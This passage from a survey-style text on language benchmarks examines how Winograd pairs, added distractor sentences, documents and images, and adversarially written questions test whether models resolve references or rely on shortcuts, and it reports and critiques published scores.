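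Elazar and colleagues tested directly for shortcuts by deleting parts of the sentences. In one version they deleted both candidates, so the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part containing the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both versions, the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The table also covers the original set without 37 sentences that other researchers had marked as solvable by word association. In one of those, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, a word people use for roofs but not for trees.

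| Test set | Text the model received | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Guessing) | | 50% | 25% |
| Original set | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| | Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| | Part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Original set without associations | Full sentence | 89.5% | 79.1% |
| | Candidates deleted | 58.1% | 34.4% |
| | Part with the pronoun | 59.9% | 25.0% |
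| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| | Candidates deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| | Part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |

Experts wrote the original set carefully, yet with the candidates deleted the model still got 40.4% of the pairs right, 15 points above chance. WinoGrande has fewer such unwanted cues. Elazar and colleagues assume that people could not solve the sentences without the candidates, and therefore treat any score above chance as evidence of these cues. That seems too strict for the trophy sentence, since a person who knows the two options can guess which object was supposed to go inside the other. Their explanation better fits another item, in which a man has broken ankles and crutches, and "they" should be unnecessary in a month. The word "unnecessary" goes with crutches whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

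Group scoring, like pairing itself, does not help when a word association solves both sentences, as in the racecar pair. The group score is then as inflated as the single score.

### Models without special training

RoBERTa-large had been trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande sentences. To test how models perform without such training, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate and hid the word that differs between the paired sentences. The model had to fill the gap in "because the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small", and do the same for "because the suitcase is too ___".

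On WinoGrande, all six models tested got both sentences right in only 7.6% to 20.8% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The single-sentence scores suggest a different explanation from the study's conclusion that the models performed at random. RoBERTa-large got 54.9% of single sentences right but only 12.5% of pairs, so it was right on exactly one sentence in about 85% of pairs. In those pairs it chose the same word both times, perhaps because that word was more common.

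The finding did not extend to the original set either. RoBERTa-large got 47.8% of the pairs right there, and ALBERT-xxlarge, a related model, got 57.6%. Without the 37 associative sentences, they still scored 42.5% and 54.8%. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it had fewer giveaways, but acknowledged that its sentences are less natural, which might have confused models that had never trained on them. For example, one sentence compares a "steel property" with a "wooden property".

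Later models greatly improved on the near-chance result on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with only a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) gave newer models three examples each and tested them on the 1,767 English test sentences and on a careful human translation into Estonian.

| Model | English | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
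| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 55.5% | 54.2% |

These scores are for single sentences, but they limit how low the pair scores can be. If every sentence has a partner and a system gets a share *s* of the sentences right, it gets at least 2*s* − 1 of the pairs completely right, even if each error falls in a different pair. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that minimum is 89.4%. The real figure could be lower, because many of the test sentences have no partner and the errors may be concentrated in the complete pairs, but it could not be close to 25% unless almost all the sentences lacked partners. The small Llama model is still near chance.

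Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scores nearly as high as the test allows. While translating the test, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 sentences, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four large open models averaged only 56.5% on those sentences in English. A perfect reader who guessed on them and got half right would score about 97.5% overall. Newer models can therefore gain at most a few points, and a difference of one or two points between them means little.

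Translation can also create shortcuts. One English item asks whether beans or meat made a girl full. A machine translation into Estonian used a verb form that fits only a singular noun, so grammar alone showed that the answer was meat. The human translator rephrased the sentence to remove the clue.

### Rewording the sentences

A model that resolves the reference in a sentence should also resolve it in a paraphrase. For *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the WinoGrande development set so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. They discarded 82 items that broke the rules for Winograd schemas, and also reworded 100 sentences from the original set. All the models they tested did worse on the reworded development set.

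| Model | WinoGrande | Reworded | Original set (sample) | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |

The larger drop on the original set may come from memorization, since its sentences have been online for years. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the drop on WinoGrande, because Pythia's score fell by 11 points even though its training data contained none of the development sentences.

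Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning because scores dropped when the sentences were reworded, but they also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, they put each candidate in the blank and measured the probability the model gave to the words after it. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the candidate itself. This favours common words, and also short ones, because the measure multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces into which the model splits a candidate. The researchers mention the scoring as a possible cause of the drop, although they consider the new method better. Measuring how much of the drop comes from the wording would require a test that changes only the wording.

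A follow-up study found no evidence that the reworded test, WinoWhat, is a better guide to other abilities than WinoGrande. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models and found that the two tests ranked them differently. They compared both rankings with the models' results on eight other tasks. On a task about characters' false beliefs, the correlation was 0.88 for WinoGrande and 0.35 for WinoWhat, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On most tasks, the original and revised tests did not differ reliably. None of the eight tasks measures reference resolution directly, so WinoWhat might still be the better test of that. Success on schemas also does not necessarily extend to ordinary pronouns. Porada (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, found that models that did well on schemas did relatively poorly on some pronouns in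 natural text.

### Switching the names

Expert-written pairs are slow to produce, so Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KnowRef Coreference Corpus*, made test items from existing text. Their program searched Reddit, Wikipedia and film subtitles for sentences that mention two people and then use a pronoun. In one, Warren tries to apologise to Rose, "but she refuses to accept". The gender of the names shows that "she" is Rose. The program changed Warren to Wanda, so that "she" could refer to either person and a reader has to know that the person receiving an apology is the one who can refuse it. The program also removed sentences in which singular or plural forms would reveal the answer.

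For the training sentences, the clue that the program deleted also supplied the correct answer, so no person had to label them. An annotator checked a sample of 100 of these answers and judged 86 correct. Six people labelled candidate test sentences, and the researchers kept those on which at least five agreed. The final dataset has 7,455 training sentences and 1,269 test sentences. People scored 92% on a sample of the test. The systems of 2018 scored between 49% and 65% on the sentences where they chose one of the two people. A year later, RoBERTa-large reached 85.6% after training on WinoGrande.

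KnowRef sentences do not come in pairs, but a program can make a partner for a sentence by switching the names. "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him" becomes "Paulo tells Alex, but he does not believe him", and the answer changes from Paulo to Alex. Emami and colleagues measured consistency, the percentage of sentences for which a system's answer changes when the names are switched. An older rule-based system scored 0%, so it was choosing by the names alone. BERT scored 69%. Adding a switched copy of every training sentence raised BERT's consistency to 89% and its accuracy from 61% to 71%.

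A system can be highly consistent without using the meaning of the sentences. The nearest-noun rule picks Paulo in the first sentence and Alex in the second, so it would score 100% on consistency, and in this example it is right both times. One of the systems tested had a consistency of 76% but an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Switching names exposes rules that depend on the names but not rules that depend on word order, whereas a Winograd pair exposes both. The advantage of switching is that a program can do it thousands of times.

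### Changing the conditions in a question

Related questions can test descriptions as well as pronouns. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2023) builds clusters of questions from a database of facts. One cluster asks for pianists born in Paris, for pianists born in Paris who play Western classical music, and for Western classical pianists not born in Paris. David Fray, a classical pianist from Tarbes, is a correct answer only to the last. A system that looks for French pianists and ignores the word "not" will get at least one question in the cluster wrong.

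In the main version of the test, a system receives 100 names and has to select all the correct ones. Many of the wrong names fit part of the description, so they work as matching distractors. The score for each question is the F1 between the selected names and the correct ones. The score for a cluster is the lowest F1 on any of its questions, just as Elazar and colleagues use the minimum for pairs.

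| System | Average F1 per question | Average lowest F1 per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting all 100 names | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| OPT-175B with eight examples | 38.5 | 15.5 |
| Best trained system, which searches for evidence | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Trained system that receives the right evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the best system's drop of 25.9 points as a lack of robustness to small changes in a question. Part of the drop has a simpler cause. Selecting every name without reading anything also produces a drop of 20.7 points, because some questions in a cluster have fewer correct answers than others and the lowest score tends to come from those. Winograd pairs avoid this problem because a guesser has the same odds on both sentences.

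The drop is only 11.6 points when the system is given the right evidence, so much of the difficulty is in finding it. But this setup also makes the task easier in another way, because the supplied sentences only ever support a candidate. The system never has to use the fact that Fray was born in Tarbes. It can reject him as a Paris-born pianist because no sentence about his birthplace is supplied.

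## Adding a false candidate to a passage or an image

Adding a false candidate to the passage of an existing question takes less work than writing a Winograd pair, which requires finding the one word that changes the answer. Researchers leave the question and the correct answer unchanged, and test the same system on the passage with and without the false candidate. Each item serves as its own comparison, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain a change in the score.

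The addition also makes the passage longer, and a system may do worse on longer passages whatever they contain. A careful experiment therefore has a third version, with an addition of similar size that contains no candidate:

effect of the candidate = score with a harmless addition − score with the false candidate

Many studies leave out the third version. Counting how many of the new wrong answers match the planted candidate can partly make up for this.

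### One added sentence

Jia and Liang's program AddSent adds one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. It works in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a vector space, where words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
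2. **Pick a fake answer.** Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types and chose one fake answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as the name of anything in particular, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
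4. **Have people correct and check it.** Five online workers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

The first step keeps the original answer correct, because a sentence about NBC doesn't answer a question about ABC. This step rarely fails. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means almost the same thing.

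Several edited sentences may remain after the last step. AddSent tries all of them on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The AddOneSent variant picks one at random without querying the system. Jia and Liang tested both people and sixteen published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Average F1 | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
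| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human score of 79.5 on AddSent overstates how much the added sentences confuse people. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of an item, and people make careless mistakes on any version. If readers slip at random 5% of the time, at least one of five attempts will be wrong on about 23% of questions, even if all five passages are identical. AddOneSent gives readers one attempt, so its human score of 89.2 is fairer. The fairer score for the systems is likewise 46.6, a fall of 29 points, compared with 3 for people.

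Jia and Liang did not add a harmless sentence for comparison, but the wrong answers show that the false candidate caused most of the fall in scores. When any of the four systems they examined closely had been right on the original passage and was wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Word matching explains these errors well. When the program changes one or two words, a long question keeps most of its wording, so the added sentence resembles it more closely than it would a short question. Of the questions that the stronger version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong.

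Jia and Liang also tried adding strings of words that state nothing. A program called AddAny searched for ten words, some of them from the question, that would make a particular system answer wrongly. It lowered the average F1 of the four systems from 75.7 to 6.7, compared with 31.3 for AddSent. But its strings exploited weaknesses specific to single systems. Strings that lowered one system's F1 to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61, while AddSent sentences chosen to make that same system fail left the others between 33 and 40. A weakness that several systems share is more likely to be a general shortcut such as word matching.

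A system can pass this test without resolving references. If it required the exact words "ABC" and "domestic", it would reject the sentence about NBC without working out what the question refers to. Consistent with this, the question shared four consecutive words with the original passage in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF stayed correct, compared with 21.0% of those where it failed. A correct answer therefore suggests that a system isn't matching words loosely, but it could still be matching them strictly. The fake answers are also often easy to rule out. A system that knew roughly what a television division is could dismiss Central Park.

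### A recipe that gives itself away

A system trained on AddSent's passages can use the added sentence's fixed position and the fixed list of fake answers as shortcuts. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on such passages, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, so that the fake answer for a person was Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained system's F1 on these passages was 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of the system without the extra training.

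*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* addresses the objection with a revised method, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the sentence at a random place and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same answer type. The study trained a stronger system on three datasets, two of which included added sentences in 20% of the examples.

| Training data | Original passages | Sentence last | Sentence first | Random place | First, with new fake answers |
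|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The system trained with AddSent did well only when the added sentence came last. Its position was a more important cue than the fixed list of fake answers. When the sentence was placed randomly but the fake answers still came from the original list, the trained system scored 73.65 in the last column, only about three points below the full method.

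Training on varied data closes most of the gap, but it does not show what the system learned. Every distractor in the table is an altered copy of the question, rewritten as a statement. A system could score 77 by ignoring any sentence that repeats the question with a word or two changed. A better check would use distractors that no program derived from the question, such as the date of Krasiński Palace in the rewritten Warsaw passage.

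### Added documents for chained questions

Distractors are harder to design for chained questions, because they must prevent a system from answering with the last step alone. One HotpotQA question asks for the headquarters location of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. One document names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and another places its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the other eight documents mentions a headquarters, so a system can find the answer by looking for that word, without identifying Warrier's employer.

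Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 questions that they sampled. That is broadly in line with the audit by Min and colleagues, whose solver answered most HotpotQA questions from one paragraph at a time. Jiang and Bansal's program, AddDoc, repairs the question about Warrier as follows:

1. It copies the document that contains the answer and replaces "Mumbai" with a similar word, "Delhi".
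2. It replaces the company's name with a random title from elsewhere in HotpotQA, here "Valencia Street Circuit". Without this change, the copy would place Warrier's employer in Delhi and the question would have two answers.
3. It adds the real article with that title, so that a system cannot spot the fake by looking for a title that appears nowhere else.

Each new document replaces one the question does not need, so the number of documents stays the same. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions and found none in which the false document contradicted the correct answer.

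The tests included four fake documents for each document that contained the answer. The baseline system compares the question with the documents in one step. The two-step system has an extra component that can attend to one part of the question and then another. Some versions also learned to mark the sentences that support the answer.

| System (exact match) | Original | With false documents | With false documents, after training on them |
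|---|---|---|---|
| One-step baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| One-step, marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

In 96.3% of the baseline's new errors, the answer included text from a false document. Learning to mark the evidence reduced the one-step system's loss from 16 points to 9, which makes sense because the evidence includes the sentence about Warrier's job. The two-step system started five points ahead of the baseline but still lost 13 points, so its design helped less than its higher scores suggest.

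Some HotpotQA questions need only one document, as Min and colleagues also found, and adding documents cannot fix them. One example is "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" A single document identifies *The Babadook* as Kent's directorial debut and lists its producers. Jiang and Bansal advise writers to keep the last part of a chained question vague. The phrase "What government position" contains few words for a program to match, and another person's position can easily serve as a distractor.

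### False chains for language models

Five years later, AddDoc no longer lowered models' scores. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried it on three open language models with 2,000 questions. Llama-2-13B rose from 50.3 to 51.7 F1, Llama-2-70B rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral stayed at 58.0.

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models use subtler shortcuts than overlapping words. The fake documents may also have been too crude. AddDoc's example describes a company named after a street circuit and headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra", although Delhi is not in Maharashtra. A model that has learned a little geography might reject such a document without following the chain.

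Their own distractors form a complete alternative chain of facts. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played home games. The program changes "home" to "playoff" in the question, and GPT-4 writes two paragraphs that answer the altered version. The first places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500 spectators. In the real paragraphs, the team's home arena is the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. Both chains lead from the team to an arena to a number, and only the word "home" in the question shows which one to follow.

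The table shows F1 with and without the false paragraphs. In the last two columns, the false paragraphs either form a complete chain or come from different altered questions and do not connect.

| Model | Original | With false paragraphs | Drop, complete chain | Drop, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
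| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

A complete false chain hurt the three open language models more than unconnected paragraphs did. Longformer, a smaller model of an older kind, lost more to the unconnected paragraphs, as a word matcher would. GPT-3.5 did not follow the pattern of the other language models, and in most rows the unconnected paragraphs alone account for more than half of the loss. The evidence that false chains mislead language models more than good distractors alone comes mainly from Llama-2-13B.

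GPT-4 was more resistant. On 250 questions, it dropped from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

The human evidence is weaker than in Jia and Liang's study. Five participants answered 49 of the altered questions by choosing from four or five options, and they saw only the relevant sentences, not ten full paragraphs. Individually, they were right 70.6% of the time. Pooling their votes raised this to 84.6%, and at least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions. The participants never answered the same questions without the distractors, so we cannot tell how much the distractors lowered their accuracy. Some of them also called the task "a bit tricky". Bhuiya and colleagues nevertheless take the results as strong evidence that the distractors do not affect people.

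### Reasoning models, and true or false distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, repeated the experiment on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each MuSiQue question in their test, NoisyBench, the model received the original item, the item with a random document added, or the item with a document that a language model had written to resemble the question. Earlier studies left out the harmless version with the random document. The last column shows the score with the random document minus the score with the document written to resemble the question.

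| Model | No addition | Random document | Question-like document | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 41.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 80.0 to 67.2, but almost all of that drop also occurred with a random document. Without this control, the drop would look like confusion between similar candidates. Random text hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but question-like text cut its score by more than half.

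These models are from 2025. Gemini's large drop does not necessarily mean that it confuses one thing with another. A document written to resemble a question can mislead by truthfully describing something else, as AddSent's sentence about NBC is meant to, or by making a false claim about the subject of the question. A model that answers from the false claim has relied on a bad source, but it may still have resolved the reference correctly.

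*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates false text from text that is true but misleading. Each of its 959 questions comes with three short texts. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one text gives the correct figure, another truthfully gives the figure for 2016, and the third falsely gives the 2016 figure for 2015. Both misleading texts therefore support the same wrong option. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often each model switched to the wrong option supported by the misleading texts on questions it could answer without any text.

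| Text supplied | Switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| True text about another year, place or entity | 29.3% |
| The same, with the correct text | 0.9% |
| False text about the right one | 75.4% |
| The same, with the correct text | 21.0% |

The second row is the closest to AddSent, because the model is given the right statement beside a true statement about something else. This almost never misleads small models of the current generation. False claims still do, especially when they come before the correct text. Models switched 38.1% of the time in that order and 3.9% of the time in the opposite order.

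The 0.9% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the models already knew the answers and had two short texts to compare instead of a full passage. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* that, in long prompts of fixed length, distractors in the same format as the target caused a larger drop than any other kind of distractor they tried.

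The figure also doesn't show that the models notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether the true but misplaced text applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the time that it did not. Even when they recognised this, they chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time if that text was all they had. The models may choose whichever text fits the question best, and a strict word matcher would do the same when one text says 2015 and the other says 2016.

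### A second object in the picture

Questions about images have the same weakness as the passage with one date. If a question about "this lake" comes with a photograph that shows only one lake, a system does not have to work out which lake the phrase refers to.

Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, studied two benchmarks, InfoSeek and E-VQA, in which a system has to recognise what a photograph shows and then look up a fact about it in Wikipedia. They placed a second photograph beside the first and kept the correct answer. A question about Elk Lake, for example, comes in two new versions:

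- In the same-category version, the second photograph shows another lake, Lake Turgoyak, on the left. The question now specifies the lake "on the right".
- In the different-category version, the second photograph shows a lizard, and the question stays as it was.

A system can choose between a lake and a lizard by matching the word "lake", so the different-category version requires only type matching. In the same-category version, both candidates are lakes and only "on the right" distinguishes the target, which isolates the step from a description to one particular object. A system that does well with the lizard and badly with the second lake probably recognises types but does not resolve the description.

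That interpretation holds only if everything else is equal, but a two-panel picture also differs in format from a single photograph. Ma and colleagues therefore added two controls, one with a blank panel beside the target and one with the target photograph shown twice. The table shows how often the initial search ranked the right Wikipedia article first.

| Beside the target photograph | InfoSeek | E-VQA |
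|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 12.8% |
| The same photograph again | 36.9% | 9.9% |
| A blank panel | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| An object of a different category | 20.4% | 2.9% |
| An object of the same category | 14.7% | 3.5% |

Much of the drop in scores comes from the layout. On InfoSeek, adding a blank panel lowers the score by 17 points, compared with 28 for adding a second object of the same category. The objects do add to the difficulty, as Ma and colleagues say, but how much depends on the control. The same-category object lowers the score by 11.5 points relative to the blank panel and by 22 relative to the doubled photograph.

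The comparison between categories is less informative than it was designed to be, because this search does not use the question. It converts the whole picture into one vector and looks for Wikipedia images with similar vectors. Its failures therefore don't show whether a system can understand words like "on the right".

Later stages do use the question. Ma and colleagues tested three complete systems, and all of them lost many correct answers:

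| System (answers correct on InfoSeek) | Target alone | Different category | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 40.1% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Wiki-PRF | 43.9% | 25.9% | 23.6% |
| EchoSight | 38.7% | 17.8% | 15.9% |

Adding the same-category object lowers scores by at most about two points more than adding the lizard. On E-VQA, all three systems did slightly better with the same-category object than with the lizard. The search probably fails in both versions before the description can matter, since the same-category version should be clearly harder if the description were the main problem. Wiki-PRF has a tool for locating an object within a picture, but on InfoSeek it used the tool less often when there were two objects, 266 times instead of 383.

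People also had to identify the target, although they were given the right Wikipedia text. They answered 89.5% of the different-category questions and 86.0% of the same-category ones on InfoSeek, and 96.0% and 87.5% on E-VQA. Some of the added difficulty therefore comes from flawed items. For example, a question about the London skyscraper 30 St Mary Axe refers to the building "on the right", but the right-hand photograph shows several buildings. Different-category questions can be flawed too. In one about a plant, the added photograph of a mountain also contained trees.

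### Extra pictures without a false candidate

An added image can hurt performance even if it contains nothing that could be the answer. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five visual perception tests and paired each with its own image plus zero to five others. They mostly chose the extra images at random and then screened them. For the question "Where is the beer bottle?", the screening was meant to reject any image that contained a beer bottle or could support an answer. One of the five tests came with its own extra images, which they kept.

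Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 points with five. When the extra images were solid black and the same size, it fell by 0.9 points with one and 3.2 points with five. So about three quarters of the loss with five images came from their content, although the screening had removed most of the false candidates.

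To test whether the models were using the wrong image, Huynh and colleagues asked each model to select the relevant image before answering. With five extra images, LLaVA-OneVision selected correctly in only 26% to 34% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL selected correctly in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the test, yet its accuracy in answering still fell by 13.1 points. Telling Qwen which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points. Its accuracy recovered completely when it had selected the right image and the researchers removed the others.

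Most of Qwen's errors are therefore not errors of reference. It correctly identified which image the question was about but still answered wrongly while the others were present. A wrong answer about one of two lakes could have the same cause, which could be tested by asking the system to mark the lake on the right before it answers.

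## Writing and filtering questions against a model

Jia and Liang's AddSent tries several false sentences on a system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Benchmark builders can also use a model while they create the questions. In one procedure, people write questions while a model answers live, and they keep those it misses. In another, an algorithm deletes the questions that a simple classifier can predict. In a third, a program picks the wrong options that most resemble the right one. All three tend to produce questions that are hard for models, but researchers disagree about whether this difficulty makes the questions a better test of the intended ability.

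### Writing while a model answers

Quizbowl is a quiz game for school and university teams. Each question is a paragraph of clues about an unnamed person, place or thing, starting with the hardest clue, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, built a writing tool for these questions. It shows the model's top five guesses as the author types, and highlights the words that influenced the model most. Their example is a question about Johannes Brahms:

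1. The author writes that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed "this composer" some pieces. The model immediately answers Brahms, because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article.
2. The author replaces the name with a description, "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model now guesses Chopin.
3. The author adds the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the model recovers. When the author gives the title in German, it fails again.

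The second step improves the question as a test of reference resolution, because a name no longer reveals the answer. The third step mostly tests whether the model can connect a German title with an English one. Both count equally as successes against the model.

115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search engine that matches words and 406 against a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and they answered the new ones earlier. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on questions written against the search engine.

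Questions written against the search engine were also hard for the neural models, but those written against the neural network barely affected the search engine. Some of the difficulty therefore came from one model's faults.

In a sample of 100 questions, the writers paraphrased familiar clues in 38%, used clues the models had never seen in 26%, and required several steps of reasoning in 25%. Only 7% contained "entity type distractors", the study's term for clues that suggest the wrong type of answer, which are different from same-type distractors. A question about Bill Clinton, for example, starts with his appearance in a film, and the neural network's answer is the actor Don Cheadle.

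### When false candidates work best

In a 2022 contest, each team wrote 100 questions about short passages, trying to fool a question-answering model. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) describe the approach of the leading team, linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. The model got 62% of their questions wrong, a figure calculated before the organisers checked the questions.

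The team first studied how the model chose its answers. When given a passage about the Texas coloniser Stephen Austin and a question about the 1997 Golden Globe for Best Actor, the model answered "Stephen Austin", an example of type matching. When given a nonsensical question, it returned words next to the part of the passage most similar to the question, which is close to word matching.

False candidates were among the team's most successful tools. They worked best when the passage contained many entities of the wanted type and the correct answer was not the most prominent one. The team calls this observation anecdotal, but it makes sense, because extra candidates make a random guess less likely to succeed and a program that always picks the most prominent entity will be wrong.

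One of their questions asks how to classify a dust belt that has a radius of 80 to 90 astronomical units (AU) and "relatively sharp boundaries" around a star. In the passage, wide belts have radii over 50 AU, and narrow belts have radii of 20 to 30 AU "and relatively sharp boundaries". The model answered "narrow belts", a matching distractor, although the radius makes the belt wide.

The team wrote few questions about coreference, because these need a passage with several things that a pronoun could refer to. In one such passage, the founders of Hogwarts worry about what will happen "after their deaths", and the question asks whose death the wizards who started the school were worried about. The model answered "Godric Gryffindor" instead of "the founders". This counts as an error, but the answer is incomplete rather than plainly wrong, since Gryffindor was one of the founders.

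### Quoref, a benchmark for coreference

Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a live model to build *Quoref*, a test of coreference. Online workers looked for expressions in a Wikipedia paragraph that refer to the same thing, then wrote a question that connects them. One paragraph says that Byzantine nobles were devoted to *tzykanion*, now known as polo, and later that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". The question asks for the Byzantine name of the game Basil excelled at. The paragraph also contains a distractor of the same type, the board game *tavli*.

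As a worker wrote each question, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer it, and the worker could submit the question only if BERT's answer differed from their own. This produced more than 24,000 questions. Dasigi and colleagues read 100 of them and judged that 78 required coreference. The other 22 included "Which city was bombed?", which passed the BERT filter even though type matching can answer it, since Bristol is the only city in the paragraph.

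Quoref excluded questions that its screening BERT model answered correctly, so that model would score zero on it. After training on Quoref's own questions, BERT scored 66.4 F1, compared with 70.5 for the best system and 93.4 for people. Its earlier failures therefore came largely from its training and don't show that it couldn't learn to answer the questions. It may have learned to resolve references, but it may also have learned shortcuts specific to Quoref, such as picking the paragraph's main character. Consistent with that shortcut, the answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph for 51% of the questions the retrained BERT answered correctly and 12% of those it got wrong.

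Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, looked for further shortcuts by training a model on only the sentence most similar to each question. The model could answer 50.7% of Quoref's development questions. This shows that many of the questions don't require a system to follow a reference across a paragraph, though some of these may still need coreference, since a name and its pronoun can be in the same sentence.

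Wu and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the live model, which had been trained on SQuAD and so may have failed on Quoref because the texts and clues were unfamiliar.

They also had a student write 200 new questions about the same paragraphs, following rules instead of testing the questions against a model. The two connected expressions had to be in different sentences, and the paragraphs had to contain many names and pronouns. Systems scored 13 to 18 points lower on these questions than on Quoref, and the model trained on single sentences could answer 35.4% of them. The set is small and one person wrote it, but the results suggest that clear instructions can do more than a model to make questions difficult.

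### Deleting what a classifier can predict

WinoGrande's builders let people write freely and filtered afterwards. Their algorithm, AFLite, looks for sentences whose answers a simple program can predict from patterns in the rest of the dataset. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran it as follows:

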